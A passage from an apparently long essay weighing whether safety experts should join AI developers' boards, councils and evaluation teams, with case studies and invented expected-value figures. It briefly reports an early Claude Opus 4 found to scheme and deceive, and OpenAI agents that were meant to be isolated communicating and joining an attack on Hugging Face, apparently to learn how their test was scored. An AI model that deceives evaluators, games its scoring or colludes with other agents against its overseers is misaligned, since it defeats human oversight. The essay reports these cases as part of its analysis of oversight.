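Acceptance by employees and investors is harder to secure, but the events of 2026 suggest it is possible. OpenAI's researchers and investors tolerated two pauses in three months without any public revolt. The chief executive supported both pauses, however, and everyone could see what had gone wrong at Hugging Face. Directors who acted against the chief executive, on evidence they couldn't publish, would have a much harder time. They might do better with a short delay than with a dismissal. Their chances would improve further if the company had announced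 beforehand what kind of test result would lead to a delay, because employees and investors could then see it as the company keeping its word.

An expert can make her decisions more acceptable by never asking for anything that would cost investors much, but she presumably joined in case the company one day needed to do something very expensive. OpenAI's directors had the votes to take such a step in 2023. If Kolter's committee ever halts a release worth billions of dollars, that will test whether the 2025 agreements have changed what employees and investors will accept.

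## Advisory boards, expert councils and outside evaluators

Most outside experts who work with AI companies have no vote on company decisions. They can try to persuade managers, or threaten to complain publicly or leave, but they can't dismiss a chief executive or hold back a release. Companies often announce the experts' names anyway. Such an expert bears less responsibility than a director who votes for a reckless release, but she also gets less in return for lending her name, and she may hear about an important decision on the same day as everyone else.

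### Google's council of 2019

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days. Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, announced it on 26 March 2019 at a conference organised by MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that Google hoped philosophers, engineers and policy experts would help it deal with the moral hazards of AI without "press scandals, employee protests, or legal trouble". Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, who would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a report on the discussions but gave the members no say over any project.

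Thousands of employees then signed an open letter against one of the eight members, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* recounts that they objected to her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Another member ran a drone company, and Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reports that her presence revived worries about military uses of AI. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned within a week because he didn't think the council was the right forum, according to Mobile World Live. Google closed the council on 4 April, apparently before it had met.

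The members can't have known much about Google's projects when they agreed to join, so the public could learn hardly anything from their acceptance about how responsible the company was. The employees worried instead that Google's invitation honoured James, as Levy thinks invitations from respected hosts honour the people invited. On this view, the other members were lending their credibility to James as well as to Google. An expert who joins a council before she knows who else will be on it takes this risk without being able to judge it.

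### Axon's armed drones

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, let its AI ethics board see far more. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists what nine members thought they had achieved. Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrawn a tool for collecting social media data, and promoted laws to control licence-plate readers. The members had also learned what the company was considering building, and could warn legislators and the public about it.

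In the spring of 2022 the board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Its members understood that Axon might go ahead regardless, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need, and they began work on a public report.

On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a different and much larger plan to place armed drones in schools and other public places and surround them with cameras that streamed live video. Members had pleaded with the company to pull back. They said it had bypassed its commitment to consult them and was proposing the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years.

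Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, at first said he was going ahead with the Taser drone, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). On 6 June nine of the 13 board members resigned, and the company paused the project. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) quotes the company as saying it meant the announcement to start a conversation. Barry Friedman, one of the nine, thought Smith had bypassed the board. He pointed out that Axon couldn't have produced anything for a couple of years, so no emergency justified the rush. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* also reports Smith's complaint that the members left before he could address their technical questions.

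This is about as clear a success as an advisory board can have. The members had a simple demand, they resigned together, and the company did what they wanted within days, much as the Scottish football club did when its sponsor and captain left. The resignations probably mattered, though the plan had also alarmed people outside the board. But the members could use this tactic only once, because it removed them from the board. The Markup (2023) reported that September that Axon had since bought a maker of military drones, and the nine who had objected to armed drones in schools were no longer on the board to question its plans.

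### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Several of the largest technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a forum where they could work with researchers and campaigners. Access Now, a digital rights group, joined in the hope that the partnership would create and enforce ways of holding people accountable for the harms of AI. The group resigned in October 2020, after about a year.

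In its letter Access Now wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", and that the role of groups like itself was shrinking. Its other reason for leaving was that it wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, and the partnership's members disagreed too much to produce anything it could use. This calls for some caution about the first reason, because an organisation that wants to ban a product is likely to be disappointed by a forum that includes the companies selling it, even if the forum does some good.

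Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, replied that her staff worked closely with the companies to change how they behaved, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat also reported that the partnership published its members' names but rarely revealed which of them had contributed to a policy paper. This is bad for members who are critics, because readers may assume they endorsed papers they opposed. If a paper recommends careful use of facial recognition, a legislator who sees a well-known campaign against the technology among the members may assume that the campaign agreed to the paper, or at least found it acceptable, when it may have opposed all of it. A member can correct the mistake by publishing a dissent each time, or it can leave the partnership, as Access Now did.

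### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published on 14 October 2025, introduced a group of psychologists, psychiatrists and other researchers who would advise the company, ask it questions and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, and said that their feedback had shaped the messages it sends parents when a teenager seems to be in distress. It also acknowledged, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

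Hours later Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" and said that it planned to go ahead. The members objected unanimously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. They thought users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors would get round the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

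NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*, drawing on the same report, says that OpenAI's system at one stage mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults, and that roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors could have got through.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it was working closely with the council's experts and would soon introduce a feature for contacting someone a user trusts. This may well have been true, and the feature may be a good one. But until the *Journal*'s report in March, parents who read this had no way of knowing that the same experts had unanimously opposed another product a month before the update.

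OpenAI postponed adult mode early in March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. It is hard to say how much the council influenced this. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those who pushed back, but suggests that the investors may have been decisive, because they saw a reputational risk with "relatively small upside". Engineers were also struggling to stop the model from producing illegal material. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, mentions staff and investors but not the council.

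The council's advice may have influenced OpenAI, which said it wanted to do long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. Attachment was one of the council's main objections. The leak could also have helped, because seeing that phrase in the newspapers would probably have worried an investor concerned about reputation. If so, the advice had more influence after it became public than it had in the meeting.

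The council began with eight members, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. OpenAI's announcement now lists six, omitting Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford without explanation. They may have left for ordinary reasons, but the public would see the same change in the list if an adviser had resigned in protest and kept quiet about it.

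### Dan Hendrycks at xAI

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks became safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had published a short statement that May warning of the risk of extinction from AI (Time). His terms address the conflict of interest that troubled Carlsmith's readers, since he has no shares in xAI and takes $1 a year. When he began advising Scale AI, a company that labels data for training models, he told Fortune (2024) that it paid him $12 a year.

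Hendrycks described his work for xAI in Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025). He assesses dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, tries to keep xAI's models below set risk thresholds, and then tries to make those thresholds stricter. He also measures political bias. After Grok produced antisemitic remarks in 2025, he said, xAI introduced more checks and longer delays before releasing updates. Those changes would be a real improvement, but he presented them as a consequence of the incident, and xAI might have made them without him.

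Hendrycks has also defended xAI in public. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading developers usually publish. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless and claimed that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release. Hendrycks called that claim "false", Futurism reported. He said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, according to Fortune (2025).

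His critics worked for xAI's competitors, and he was presumably right about the facts. But the report was missing, so people outside the company had to take a respected person's word that somebody had checked how dangerous the model was. A table of results would have let other researchers judge the danger themselves. xAI did publish a document on Grok 4's safety that August, but people were deciding whether to use the model during the weeks before it appeared.

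xAI's later record is mixed at best. People used Grok to fabricate sexual images of real people, including children, as Inquirer recalls. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI risk in October 2026, senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) says that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had received a subpoena and didn't attend. An adviser on a dollar a year can't be blamed for all of this, but it does make his remark to Observer that Musk takes safety "much more seriously" than other companies harder to accept. He based it on Musk's support for a Californian safety bill that Hendrycks had helped to write.

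### What a clean test result is worth

Evaluators, unlike advisers, produce findings about a particular model. Before a launch, a developer typically gives an outside organisation access to some version of the model for a few days or weeks. The testers try to get it to do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack or deceive the people supervising it, and write up what happened. The developer then summarises their results in the model's system card, near its own reasons for releasing the model.

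Readers of the system card see an independent organisation's name near a release decision that the organisation didn't make. The testers may have concluded only that the model failed certain tasks under certain conditions. The developer judges whether that makes the model safe enough to release.

A clean result is more reassuring when the tests are better, but a system card could report it in the same words however good they were. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 20 percent chance of having a dangerous ability. If the tests would catch the ability nine times out of ten, a clean result reduces that chance to about 2 percent (0.02 / 0.82). If the testers had so little time or access that they would catch it only three times out of ten, the chance is still about 15 percent after a clean result (0.14 / 0.94).

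Evaluators and developers usually disclose such limits. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 said that the team which later became METR had not been able to test the final version or to train the model further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. It also said that taking part in the testing wasn't an endorsement of OpenAI's release plans. When the British government founded what is now the UK AI Security Institute that year, it similarly said that the institute wouldn't aim to designate any system as safe. Like Carlsmith's essay, these disclaimers don't reach people who hear only the headline, in this case that outsiders tested the model.

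METR also disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. It said this wasn't true of its other published reports. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Not taking payment removes the most obvious reason to please a developer, but the evaluator still needs the developer to invite it back.

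System cards sometimes include an outside evaluator's unfavorable verdict. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, concluded that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so readily that Anthropic shouldn't release it. Anthropic published that conclusion in May 2025, released a later version, and said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo gave its advice while there was still time to act on it, but Anthropic was still training the model anyway, so this doesn't prove that Apollo changed the outcome.

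### When outsiders publish bad news

The most unflattering work by outside evaluators so far concerns OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI each published a report on the incident on 26 August 2026. METR found that agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating, and that hundreds had joined the attack. It thought they were mostly trying to find out how their test was scored. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which Hendrycks helps to write, covered the two outside reports within a week.

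A company that wanted only reassurance would not have let two organisations publish this. By the standard of *Decoding Intentions*, it was a fairly costly signal, and OpenAI deserves some credit for it. How much is debatable, because the breach was already public and refusing outside investigators would have looked terrible. A developer has much more to lose when it lets them publish findings about an accident nobody has heard of.

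The reports also did not visibly slow OpenAI down. It had announced its two-week pause in training before they appeared, and it restarted its largest run two days after they did. The company may have learned what it needed from the investigators in private and fixed the problem in time. The reports certainly let regulators, journalists and rival developers learn about a failure from somebody other than the company responsible.

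The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the US government's AI evaluator within the Commerce Department, has stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and it has had no permanent leader since. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials there could alter or mute the findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. It now receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

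If the centre keeps testing models in private, developers can still truthfully say that the government has examined their models, which would reassure the public without showing it the results.

### Evaluators with desks and auditors on paper

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for its rivals to agree. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October, METR's team had desks at Anthropic.

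People who work inside a company can notice things that nobody would think to include in a two-week test. OpenAI's directors in 2023 depended on a colleague's secret document to learn what was happening, and an embedded evaluator might have found out by asking around. But access doesn't give evaluators the power to block a company's decisions. Readers of METR's assessment also can't tell how much of the evidence Anthropic redacted would have helped a competitor and how much was merely embarrassing.

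Six people who eat lunch with a company's researchers will understand them better, but may also find it harder to write something that damages them. Auditors in other industries have the same problem, and some rotate their staff for that reason. To match Anthropic in substance, OpenAI would have to offer comparable access to people who could publish their main conclusions freely. Inviting more organisations to run short tests before launches wouldn't be equivalent.

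The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is broader but less demanding. The signatories promised internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. An auditor normally checks whether a company follows a standard, while an evaluator tries to find out what a model can do. Because there is no agreed standard for acceptable risk, an auditor might only confirm that a developer follows its own rules. That would have some value, since companies do break their own rules, but a reckless developer with low standards could still get a clean report.

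No court can enforce the accord. xAI signed it and was absent from the New York hearing six days later. A signature is therefore very weak evidence about a developer until the developer names its auditor and publishes the findings. The companies were also discussing whether to audit one another, according to a headline in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Rivals would have the expertise and no wish to flatter each other, but each would have a reason to be lenient because it would be audited in turn.

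### What the experts had to work with

The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the five advisory roles. "Not stated" means the company's announcement or the experts' own account doesn't mention the point.

| Case | Access to information | Power to delay | Right to publish | Payment | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Four meetings planned | None | Members could share general lessons, and Google planned a report | Not stated | One resigned, then Google closed it |
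| Axon's ethics board, to 2022 | Early sight of products and plans | None | Could inform the public, and was preparing a report | Not stated | Nine left together with a public statement |
| Access Now at the Partnership on AI, to 2020 | Meetings with companies and other members | None | Could speak for itself, but papers rarely named contributors | Not stated | Left alone with a public letter |
| OpenAI's well-being council, from 2025 | Regular check-ins and a briefing on adult mode | None | Not stated | Not stated | Two names gone without explanation |
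| Hendrycks at xAI, from 2023 | Close work with Musk and on risk tests | None stated | Speaks publicly, but gave no Grok 4 results | $1 a year, no shares | No terms stated |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Similar to an employee's | None stated | Conclusions freely, evidence after redaction | No fee, under METR's general policy | Not stated |

None of these experts is known to have had the power to delay a company's plans, so such power can't explain why some of the companies changed course. Axon and OpenAI each dropped a plan, at least for now. In both cases the experts had seen the plan before it was carried out, most or all of them had objected to a specific product, and the public had found out about it. Both companies also faced opposition from others, since OpenAI's investors disliked adult mode and many people outside Axon's board disliked the drones. xAI added its extra checks after a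 public scandal. Access Now wanted a whole group of companies to change their attitude, which is much harder to grant quickly.

Financial independence from the company seems to matter less than one might expect. Hendrycks had almost no financial reason to stay, but the company still didn't publish the Grok 4 results on time.

But these six cases are too few and too unrepresentative to support a general rule. Journalists write about boards that resign and councils whose objections leak, and seldom hear about advisers who quietly succeed or are ignored by managers. The apparent link between early information and better conduct may not be causal either, because a company that shows critics its plans early may already have been willing to listen.

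## Whether influence justifies the cover it costs

An expert with a board seat on offer can't wait for a better set of cases. The developer will gain credibility as soon as it announces her name, whereas she may or may not gain any influence. The usual argument for accepting has five premises:

1. The developer will go ahead whether or not she joins.
2. The seat gives her a real chance of changing its decisions.
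3. The good she can expect to do exceeds the harm that her reputational cover does.
4. No less compromising route would give her the same influence.
5. No moral constraint forbids the exchange.

Anyone who believes all five claims should take the seat. People who work at AI companies often cite the first, but it supports taking the seat less than they tend to think.

### One seat in numbers

Suppose a seat at an AI developer gives a safety expert a 5 percent chance of preventing a harm of 100 units, an expected benefit of 5 units. Suppose also that her presence reassures legislators, making a safety rule worth 200 units 2 percentage points less likely to pass, an expected loss of 4 units.

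(0.05 × 100) − (0.02 × 200) = 5 − 4 = 1

The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. With these figures, the seat does slightly more good than harm, but the harm from the cover offsets four-fifths of the benefit. That harm comes from a change in the rule's chances that would be almost impossible to detect. She could serve for years without seeing any sign that her name had mattered to a legislator, and still have done most of this harm.

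If her influence is half what she estimated, taking the seat produces a net loss of 1.5 (2.5 − 4). She breaks even at 4 percent, so an estimate one percentage point too high removes the gain. Hardly anyone can tell a 5 percent chance of changing a company's mind from a 4 percent chance, so she doesn't know whether taking the seat does any good.

Now suppose her estimates were right, but harm that she contributes to counts one and a half times as much as harm that she fails to prevent. The harm from the cover then counts as 6, which exceeds the benefit of the seat by 1. Two experts could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the seat is justified, and learning more about the developer wouldn't settle the question. Gardner, who sympathises with giving other people's wrongs as much weight as our own, would presumably resist the extra weight. Those who favour some extra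 weight have no obvious way to show that the multiplier should be one and a half rather than three.

| Assumption | Influence is worth | Cover costs | Net result | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her first estimates | 5 | 4 | +1 | 4 percent |
| Her real influence is half what she thought | 2.5 | 4 | −1.5 | 4 percent |
| Harm she contributes to counts 1.5 times | 5 | 6 | −1 | 6 percent |
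| Both of these | 2.5 | 6 | −3.5 | 6 percent |

### Whether the developer would go ahead anyway

One expert's refusal will seldom stop an AI developer, but she still needs a reason to take part, just as a getaway driver needs a reason to drive even if the robbery would happen without him.

Who would take the seat instead matters more. Suppose the runner-up would reassure legislators just as much but would have only a 3 percent chance of averting the harm. The result is then 3 − 4 = −1 if the expert refuses and +1 if she accepts. Accepting improves the result by 2, twice what the first calculation suggested, because the developer would have had its cover in any case. But if she gives extra weight to harm she contributes to herself, raising the 4 to 6, accepting scores 5 − 6 = −1. Refusing also scores −1, since the cover the runner-up provides isn't her doing, so the extra weight exactly cancels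 the advantage of being the better candidate.

Reasoning about who would take an expert's place can lead to extreme conclusions. BioEdge mentions the philosopher Peter Singer's utilitarian approach to complicity, which weighs good outcomes against bad. Singer has accepted that strict utilitarians would have to say that some guards at Auschwitz did no wrong, if refusing to serve would only have brought in someone more brutal. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt strict utilitarianism. At the least, an expert should be suspicious when "someone worse would do it" is her only argument.

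Sometimes the project can't go ahead without the expert. In February 2006 a federal judge told California that it could execute a prisoner named Michael Morales with its usual three drugs only if an anaesthesiologist made sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthesiologists agreed to attend, but withdrew hours beforehand when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke. The surgeon Atul Gawande describes the case in *When Law and Ethics Collide* (2006). The state postponed the execution and has executed nobody since, though years of litigation and a governor's moratorium are also major reasons for that.

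The doctors' refusal was powerful because a court had made their help a condition of going ahead. AI developers have so far invited outside experts by choice, so they can do without any particular one. If a law required an independent evaluator's report before each major release, a refusal by the few organisations able to write one could hold up a launch. The White House Accord doesn't require this, and a developer that signed it could look for a more obliging auditor. But as more outside review becomes compulsory, experts can less often say that the developer would have gone ahead without outside experts.

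### What worker directors have achieved

Germany has run something close to an experiment on minority directors. Its law gives employees a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of many companies with more than 500 workers. In most companies with more than 2,000, they get half the seats, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. These directors have secure seats, a clear constituency and often trade union backing, advantages that most safety experts lack.

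*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) estimates the effect of worker seats on company boards. From August 1994, new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees no longer had to give workers a third of the seats, but existing ones did. The study compares companies founded shortly before and after the change. It finds no effect on wages. Companies with worker directors built up more capital, which contradicts the fear that such directors deter investment.

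Employees may achieve more when they hold half the board seats. In *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (2018), Kim, Maug and Schneider found that skilled workers at such companies had some protection from layoffs when their industry was in trouble. The workers paid for it with wages about 3.3 percent lower. Unskilled workers got no such protection. In a wider review, *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer conclude that worker representation has had zero or small positive effects, partly because the laws give workers little real authority.

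Employees presumably want higher wages more than almost anything else, and holding a third of the seats on German company boards doesn't seem to get them. This is discouraging for one safety expert among seven or eight directors. But every director understands wages and knows what a rise would cost, while a safety expert may be the only person in the room who can tell whether a test result is alarming. The studies also measure average effects on routine business. If a director has a 5 percent chance of changing one critical decision in a decade, a study of average wages wouldn't detect it. So the German evidence is a reason not to expect steady influence where the majority has opposing interests, but it can't rule out the rare success that safety experts usually hope for.

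### When a vote does more than a departure

Economists have also modelled the choice between staying and leaving. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) considers companies that harm the public, for example by polluting. People who object can exit, by selling their shares or no longer buying the products, or use their voice, by voting as shareholders to make the company change. If most investors care at least a little about the harm, voting produces the best result for society and exit doesn't. If most are purely selfish, exit works better than voting, though neither generally produces the best result.

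An example shows why. Suppose a company does 100 units of harm and could stop at a cost to its shareholders of 60. An investor who owns a thousandth of the company would pay 0.06. If she cares about harm to strangers only a thousandth as much as about her own money, she counts the harm as 0.1, which is more than she would pay, so she votes to stop it. Selling her shares achieves much less, because the price falls slightly and somebody who doesn't care about the harm buys them.

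For a safety expert, this suggests looking at the other directors before the chief executive. If most of them are mildly worried about catastrophe, she might change a decision by forcing a vote on it. But if none is worried, she will lose every vote, and refusing to join may do more than joining.

The model leaves out three things that matter for AI developers. Its investors spread their money over many companies, whereas a developer's founders and staff may have most of their wealth in that one company and would lose a lot if it stopped development. The model's shareholders are also anonymous, and their owning shares doesn't reassure legislators, so they can influence the company without giving it political cover. Finally, the model assumes that winning a vote settles the matter, but when OpenAI's directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, he was reinstated within days.

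### The threat to leave

Broccardo and colleagues borrowed their terms from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman. He used "voice" for trying to change an organisation from within and "exit" for leaving it. He argued that voice is stronger when the organisation knows that the speaker could leave. A developer's managers lose nothing by ignoring the arguments of an expert who will never resign.

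In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, an organisation's leaders can prevent a damaging exit by choosing a policy the members prefer, and voice gives the members a share of the surplus from avoiding the exit. Suppose a developer would lose 10 from an expert's public resignation and 4 from adopting the safety measure she wants. The two can then bargain over a surplus of 6. If the developer would lose only 3 from her resignation, it would rather let her go. If everybody knows that she won't resign, they have nothing to bargain over.

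An expert's resignation harms a developer largely because her name is valuable to it, so an expert who provides little cover has little leverage. The choice between a well-publicised seat and a quiet advisory role is therefore partly a choice about how much cover to provide in exchange for leverage, and the worst option is to provide the cover and never use the leverage.

Some organisations would also be glad to see their critics go. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman on the "lazy monopoly", whose managers may want to give uncomfortable critics a way out. Parents who move their children from a bad state school to a private one are often those who would have complained most. A developer that has already gained publicity from a safety expert might be relieved if she left quietly for a university.

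How much she would give up by leaving or speaking up can also change while she is there. Hirschman later wrote that he had at first assumed that, loyalty aside, people generally gave up nothing by leaving, while speaking up took time and effort. Someone with shares, friends and a reputation as an insider may find the opposite, losing nothing by objecting politely in a meeting but a great deal by resigning. None of this is settled. Dowding and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, reviewed three decades of work on Hirschman's idea and called the results somewhat disappointing, because researchers had lumped together different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty.

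### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson saw this happen as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States was getting deeper into the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) wrote that many officials who doubted the war stayed in government but kept quiet or objected only mildly. They wanted to preserve their "effectiveness", the mixture of skill, style and connections that made other people listen to them. It always seemed wiser to give way on the current issue so they could be effective on the next one. Even rich and famous senior officials, whose reputations were already secure, stayed silent for fear of losing their access to power.

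He called this the effectiveness trap. An adviser who keeps quiet to preserve her influence for something important is behaving sensibly, provided she eventually uses it. But a bigger decision always lies ahead, and by the time it comes, she has had years to get used to not objecting.

Those who did speak up were treated gently. When George Ball, a senior State Department official, expressed doubts about the war, his colleagues made him the official devil's advocate and asked for his views from time to time. Thomson supposed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given the case against escalation a full hearing. The escalation continued. Thomson's White House superior called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admits that he enjoyed the sense of acceptance.

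The government also used its doubters to defend the war to the public. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, whom Thomson described as humane and brilliant, had dealt with Indochina since 1954 and had serious misgivings. He spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for the war, drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of angry clergymen, academics and Quakers. His superiors thought a doubter would be best at soothing other doubters. Critics fear that safety experts at AI companies will play a very similar role.

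Hirschman discussed Thomson's article in his 1970 book and added that an official doubter becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount what he says before he says it. He also explained that such people find it hard to resign because they would still have to live with the war, whereas someone who leaves a shop can forget about it. As the policy gets worse, they have more reason to leave but also become more convinced that someone sane must stay. If anything, this should apply more strongly to people who think their employer might destroy the world.

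This is one insider's account, and he concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Officials who stay can always say that they prevented something worse, and outsiders can rarely check whether this is true. Some officials eventually leave. Adelman's *Listen Closely* gives the example of James Mattis, who served as Donald Trump's defense secretary for two years despite profound disagreements and then resigned over them.

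The trap can easily produce a twofold error like the one in the worked example. The expert's 5 percent might combine a 20 percent chance that the developer faces a decision she could affect, a 50 percent chance that she then takes a stand, and a 50 percent chance that the others give way if she does (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05). If two years of being agreeable reduce her chance of taking a stand to 25 percent, her influence falls to 2.5 percent and the seat becomes a net loss of 1.5, even though the developer hasn't changed. Before she joins, she is least likely to doubt her estimate that she would take a stand, because it is about her own courage.

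### Who makes the estimate

The expert usually has to estimate her influence from what the developer tells her, and the developer has every reason to say it will listen. If a developer approaches several experts, and each forms an honest but uncertain view of how much she could achieve, the most optimistic one is also the most likely to accept. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize. An expert who learns that four sensible colleagues have turned down the same position should therefore lower her estimate, even if she can't find a flaw in it.

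A safety expert might have a good chance of influencing a developer that is already fairly careful and almost none of influencing a reckless one. But the cover she provides does the most harm at the reckless one, where the public most needs regulation. If she doesn't know which kind she is joining, multiplying average influence by average harm will make joining look better than it is.

An expert's views of a developer may also change once she is inside it. *Benefits and risks*, a study of aid organisations in Lebanon that accept help from companies, cites an earlier argument that close relations with an industry can alter staff members' opinion of it, until the organisation becomes an "unintentional proxy for the industry". If the expert comes to think better of the developer, she might have learned something true about it or she might have made friends there, and she would be a poor judge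 of which.

The estimate of the harm from cover is no more certain. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that cover can weaken demands for regulation, but nobody has estimated the effect of one expert's name. A defender of the seat could reasonably argue that two percentage points is far too high. If the true effect is a tenth of a point, the harm from cover is 0.2 and the seat is easily worth taking, even for someone with half the influence she imagined. Much of the disagreement about particular board seats probably comes from different, rarely stated guesses about this number.

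### Other ways to get a hearing

Taking a seat that does more good than harm can still be the wrong choice if the expert has a better option. Suppose she could advise the same developer in private, with a 3 percent chance of averting the harm and no effect on the rule. That option has a value of 3, compared with 1 for the seat, so she would do more good with less influence. This holds only if the developer would listen to her without a title, and the bargaining model suggests that a developer may listen less to someone whose departure nobody would notice.

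She could also work for a regulator, publish her own research, or help write the rule that her board seat might have weakened. Influence over one company is only a means to her goal of reducing risk, so she should compare the seat with whatever else she would do with her time and reputation. That includes options that a strict reading of the premise would let her dismiss because they don't give her the same influence.

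Arguments about aid agencies have often stalled on this question. *The Protection of Civilians and ethics of humanitarian governance* observes that some critics call a pragmatic arrangement complicity, while others admire it as a willingness to get one's hands dirty. It suggests that the disagreement often comes from different ideas about what the options were and what would have happened otherwise. Two people who disagree about a safety expert's board seat might get further if each wrote down what she would have done instead.

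### Integrity and moral self-indulgence

So far the argument has treated the expert as someone choosing among outcomes. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to this view of people in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, a chemist who has young children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George is against such weapons, but the colleague points out that the work will go on without him, and that the man who would otherwise get the job would probably pursue it with greater zeal.

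A utilitarian has to say that George should take the job, and that this is fairly obvious. Williams thought this misunderstood what it is to have convictions. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about. Asking him to set it aside because of what another chemist might do treats him as a channel through which other people's plans turn into results. Williams said this destroys George's integrity, which he connected with the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

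George's story fits the safety expert imperfectly. He is convinced that he should have nothing to do with the weapons, whereas she may believe that somebody must make AI safer, in which case joining a developer could be the fullest expression of what her life is about. Integrity becomes a problem for her later, if the job requires her to defend a release she thinks is reckless, or to say nothing about one. *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, a systematic review on health workers who refuse to take part in assisted dying, lists guilt, exhaustion and burnout among the reported consequences of violating one's conscience. If she burns out, she also loses her influence over the developer.

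The standard reply to Williams is that George is being self-indulgent, because he puts his own clean conscience ahead of the people the keener chemist's weapons will kill. Williams wrote a separate essay on this charge and thought it fair when a person is thinking about his image of himself as someone who would never do such a thing, rather than about the people affected. But a person can refuse to do something terrible while thinking only about the victims. One way to distinguish the two kinds of refusal is to ask whether the person would still refuse if nobody ever found out.

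The tradition of *dirty hands* instead holds that an act can be justified and still be wrong, which may seem contradictory. Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, described a decent candidate who can win an election only by promising school-building contracts to a crooked local boss. Walzer thought the candidate might be right to make the deal but would still be guilty of a wrong. We should want him to have scruples about it, because a politician who has none will do it again for a weaker reason. This view explains why a person who has justifiably harmed others may still owe them something, which a plain calculation of costs and benefits leaves out.

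A safety expert's obligation is fairly concrete. If her presence at a developer makes a rule less likely to pass, she can campaign for the rule. Suppose that testifying for it halves the drop in its chance of passing, from two percentage points to one. On her first estimates, the harm from the cover is then 2 and the benefit of her seat is 3. A developer that would dismiss her for testifying wanted her for the cover she provides.

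### Doctors at executions

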